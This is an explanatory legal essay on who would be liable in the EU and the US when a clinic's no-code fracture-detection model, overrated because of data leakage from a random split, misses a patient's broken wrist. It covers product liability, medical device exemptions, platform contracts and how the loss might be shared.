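Suppose a clinic in the EU trains a fracture model on a commercial no-code platform, which adapts an image model from another company (the base model) to the clinic's X-rays. Because of leakage from a random split, the platform reports that the model finds 95% of fractures. On new patients it finds only 77%, like the published fracture model. The model classifies one patient's broken wrist as normal, and staff send the patient home. The bone heals badly, which costs the patient €80,000 in lost earnings and treatment.

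The AI Act's duties don't by themselves entitle the patient to compensation, so the patient has to sue for negligence or under product liability law. In the EU, the clinic would probably be the easiest party to sue. No well-known ruling covers a model that a non-expert built or adapted, so the answers have to come from general rules and the most similar cases.

### The clinic as a manufacturer

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were careful. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the clinic's own computer or in the cloud. A manufacturer can be someone who develops a product for their own use, so the clinic can be liable without selling the model, as long as it has started using it in a commercial activity.

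Some advice for small businesses could mislead the clinic, which developed its own model and uses it on patients. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) tells Austrian firms that using software internally does not make them manufacturers. That is probably right for its example, a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, because the adviser didn't develop the software.

The closest EU ruling is the Court of Justice's *Veedfald* (2001). In 1990, a Danish hospital was preparing a kidney that Henning Veedfald's brother had donated to him. Staff flushed it with a fluid made in another hospital's dispensary. The fluid was defective, an artery became blocked, and the kidney was unusable. The local authority that owned both hospitals argued that it was not liable because the fluid had never left its control and taxpayers had paid for the treatment. The court rejected both arguments. A patient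 has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to be treated, so it makes no difference whether the hospital made the product or bought it.

That case applied the previous directive, from 1985, and concerned a fluid. But its reasoning fits a home-made fracture model well, and the new directive explicitly covers products made for publicly funded services.

A clinic that retrains a finished fracture detector can also become a manufacturer if the retraining is a substantial modification made outside the original manufacturer's control. Product safety law may define what counts as substantial. If it doesn't, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a danger. The clinic can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part of the product it didn't affect, which would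 be difficult if retraining changed weights throughout the model.

However, a modification can remain within the original manufacturer's control if that company authorised it. A company that sells a "retrain on your own images" button has arguably authorised the retraining, and would then remain liable for the result. The European Parliament and Council add that a manufacturer doesn't consent to the connection of another product merely by making it technically possible, but they don't apply this to modifications. Courts will have to decide how that statement affects fine-tuning services.

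### Proving that the model was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so the patient has to show that the model fell short of that standard. The leaky split explains why nobody noticed that the model missed so many fractures, but it is not itself the defect. The existence of a better detector doesn't prove a defect, and neither does one missed fracture, because good detectors miss some too.

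The patient must also link the injury to the defect. Let m be the share of fractures that the clinic's model finds and s the share that an acceptably safe model would find. If the safe model would find every fracture the clinic's model finds, plus some others, the share of missed fractures that it would have caught is

(s − m) / (1 − m)

With m at 77%, the clinic's model misses 23 of every 100 fractures:

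| Fractures an acceptable model finds | Extra fractures found, out of the 23 missed | Chance that it would have caught this one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 | 78% |
| 90% | 13 | 57% |
| 85% | 8 | 35% |

The case therefore depends heavily on how good a model the public is entitled to expect. Even 78% might not be enough under national laws that require a high degree of probability. The patient would also have to show that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

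The directive makes the patient's case easier to prove. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the clinic to disclose relevant evidence, and even to compile it into a new document, such as a list of which patients' X-rays were in the training and test sets. The court must presume that the model was defective if the clinic refuses, or if the model did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.

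A further presumption helps the patient when technical complexity, such as that of machine learning, makes proof excessively difficult. The European Parliament and Council give this example themselves. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. The clinic can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for example by testing the model on several hundred new patients.

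Inexperience is not a defence. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge accessible at the time, but what the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. Data leakage was a well-known problem long before the clinic trained its model. A notice that the model "may miss fractures" wouldn't be a defence either, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

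The clinic would have a similar problem with distribution shift. A manufacturer can normally argue that the defect appeared after release, but it loses that defence if the defect comes from software still within its control or from a lack of updates needed for safety. If the clinic bought a new X-ray machine and the model began to miss more fractures, the clinic couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had worked well at first.

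### The platform and the supplier of the base model

The platform's training software is itself a product, so the patient could argue that it was defective because it split the X-rays at random and displayed a misleading score. The platform would reply that it offered a group split, which the clinic chose not to use. A court assessing a product considers its instructions, but also its foreseeable use, including some misuse. A platform that advertises to people without training can easily foresee that they will accept the default split. This seems a reasonable argument for the patient, though no court appears to have accepted it.

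It is less clear whether the platform is also a manufacturer of the fracture model. The clinic supplied the images and chose the model's purpose, but the platform's software did nearly all the technical work. If the platform hosts the finished model, its software may count as a component, but the patient would still need to show that the software was defective.

The supplier of the base model has the strongest defence. A component maker is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the product that contains the component. Here, the clinic's model did badly on new patients because of how the clinic and the platform trained and tested it. The defence could fail if the base model itself had a flaw, such as a tendency to ignore fine lines in low-contrast images.

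The supplier of a free and open-source base model may be exempt from liability, but only if the model was developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading a model to a public library does not by itself count as commercial, but a company that gives a model away to attract paying cloud customers might not qualify. The European Parliament and Council describe open-source software as software that users can freely use, modify and redistribute, so an open-weight model with a restrictive licence might fall outside the exemption. The clinic would be liable for a defective component even if the component's maker was exempt.

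If more than one company is liable, the patient can claim the full €80,000 from any of them, and that company can then seek a contribution from the others. This protects the patient if the clinic goes bankrupt.

### From 9 December 2026, in some countries

The new rules cover products first sold or used from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older ones, including a model that the clinic started using in November. Under that directive, the clinic could dispute whether software was a product. If the clinic substantially modified the model the following January, the model would count as a new product.

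Member states have to write the directive into national law, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany has since finished, after its parliament passed the law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky, but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

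In a country that misses the deadline, a patient at a public hospital may be better off than one at a private clinic, because people can sometimes rely on EU directives against public bodies, but directives don't directly bind private parties. Courts must also interpret existing national law in line with a directive as far as they can.

National rules will still differ in some respects after every state has implemented the directive. Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold for the presumption in technically difficult cases, which might conflict with the directive.

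The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. If a shop's no-code model unfairly refuses someone credit, that person has to use other laws. The EU proposed separate rules on AI liability but withdrew them. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. EU lawmakers are split over the idea (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

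### When home-made software is a medical device

In the EU, software intended to diagnose an injury is a medical device, so the fracture model is one even though the clinic made it. Hospitals and clinics can avoid most of the device rules for products they make and use themselves. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) gives software that staff use on site as an example. Among other conditions, the clinic must:

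- keep the model within its own legal entity
- have a quality management system, including risk management
- meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, and publish a declaration that it does
- review how the model performs on patients and correct any problems
- show that no equivalent device with a CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, meets its patients' needs well enough

The last condition would be hard to meet, since companies already sell CE-marked fracture detectors. The clinic might meet it if those products worked badly on some of its patients, such as small children. It could not argue that the no-code model is cheaper, because the Medical Device Coordination Group excludes devices made "purely for economic motives". An app that patients use at home would not qualify either.

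A clinic that fails these conditions needs a CE mark. If it uses the model without one, the patient could benefit in court from the presumption for products that break safety rules. Failing to test the model properly would probably trigger that presumption, but forgetting to publish the declaration probably wouldn't, because the declaration does little to prevent a missed fracture.

The European Commission has proposed relaxing the exemption, which would remove the condition about equivalent devices and let institutions supply devices to each other, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. A clinic could then pass its model to a hospital with different scanners and patients, where the model might perform worse. The Council of the EU (2026) reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

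US law also treats diagnostic software as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised one such program, the wrist-fracture detector OsteoDetect, in 2018. Licensed practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice don't have to register with the FDA, so they are also exempt from the usual notification before marketing, which applies only to those who must register. It is uncertain how far this would protect a clinic whose whole staff used the model.

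### The same claim in the United States

A US patient would probably sue the clinic for negligence. The patient would have to show that the clinic owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable provider, and caused the injury by doing so. Courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

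where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm that it would remove and L the size of the loss. Suppose the clinic could test its model on 300 X-rays of new patients for $1,500 in staff time. If the test would cut the chance of a serious injury by five percentage points, and such an injury costs $90,000, the expected saving is $4,500. Skipping the test would be negligent.

The patient could also argue that the clinic should not have let software decide without a doctor checking the X-ray. This might be the simplest claim, because it doesn't require proof of data leakage.

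Strict product liability, which applies even when no one was careless, is less useful against the clinic in the US than in the EU, because most US courts treat hospitals as providers of services rather than sellers of the devices they use. It could be more useful against the platform, but product liability traditionally covers physical goods, and courts are divided over whether it covers software.

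Two rulings suggest that software companies can't count on escaping liability. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a brain-injured patient's claim about the design of a hospital's ordering software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which is relevant to suppliers of base models. Neither ruling decided who was to blame, and experts had built both products.

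To win a design-defect claim, the patient would often need to show that a safer design was feasible. DataRobot already lets builders choose a column that identifies each patient, so a platform could hardly argue that a group split was impractical. The patient might still struggle to show that the platform should have made that split the default.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the law, the clinic could still argue that the model didn't cause the injury, but not that the model alone was responsible.

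The AI LEAD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft targets the most advanced models, so it probably wouldn't help a patient injured by a small model that classifies fractures.

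### What the platform's contract can change

Amazon's standard cloud agreement has long offered services "as is" and limited Amazon's liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Google Cloud's standard terms have also disclaimed most warranties and capped liability at a year's fees. Both companies make customers responsible for their data and how they use the service.

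Such terms can leave the clinic with most of the loss. If it paid the platform €500 last year and then compensated the patient, it might recover only €500 of the €80,000. Whether the cap would hold depends on the contract and on national law, which may bar a company from limiting its liability for serious misconduct. A contract may also require the clinic to reimburse the platform for claims arising from misuse.

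The patient never agreed to these terms, so they don't limit what the patient can claim from the platform. The EU directive also prohibits any contract or national law from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. A US platform could still argue that it owed the patient no duty of care, or that its terms prohibited medical use and made the clinic's project unforeseeable. The second argument would be weak if the platform's website advertised medical examples.

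### Who should bear the loss

The case for making the clinic pay is that it chose to use the model on patients. The platform didn't know how many X-rays a doctor would check, or how much harm a missed fracture would do. The clinic could also have tested the model on recent patients and bought insurance. If the platform had reported that the model missed 23% of fractures, and the clinic had still used it without a doctor's check, there would be little reason for anyone else to pay.

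But in this case the platform reported 95%, and the staff had little reason to doubt it. Making the clinic pay might persuade it to hire an expert next time or to stop building models. Stopping would be a loss if the model could have helped patients whose X-rays would otherwise wait hours for a doctor.

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that the loss should fall on whoever can prevent accidents most cheaply, which is an argument for making the platform pay. Suppose the platform could ask every medical builder which images belong to the same patient, and split them accordingly, for $300,000 a year. With 3,000 new medical models a year, this would cost $100 per model. If it prevented only a fifth as much harm as the clinic's own $1,500 test, it would still save $900 per model. With only 100 new medical models a year, it would cost $3,000 per model and would not be worthwhile.

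But the platform can't prevent every harm. Splitting the data by patient would have produced a realistic score without improving the model, and the clinic would still have had to act on that score. The platform also relies on the clinic to identify patients correctly. If it had to pay for every missed fracture, it would probably ban medical uses or charge all its customers more, including those with low-risk uses such as predicting jacket sales.

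A compromise would share the loss but give platforms a safe harbour, which would protect them from liability if they ran a set of required checks. For image models, these could include asking whether any patients appear more than once in the data, showing how many fractures the model missed, and requiring a test on new patients before release. In the hypothetical, the platform ran none of these checks, so it would pay part of the €80,000. If it had run them and the clinic had clicked past a warning, the clinic would pay the full amount.

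The terms of a safe harbour could determine whether a harmed patient is compensated. If the clinic were uninsured and bankrupt, a patient who could not sue the platform might get nothing. The RISE Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish certain information about those products. Publishing information is a weaker condition than running checks, since the clinic's staff might not understand what they read.

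An EU country could not copy that approach, because the directive prohibits national laws that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. It might instead protect a platform only when the clinic seeks a contribution from it. The patient could then still claim the full €80,000 from any liable company, and the platform would have a financial reason to run the checks. This seems the fairest arrangement for the hypothetical, provided somebody keeps the list of checks up to date. Otherwise, a platform that passed an outdated set of checks could avoid paying for a fault it knew about and could easily have caught.
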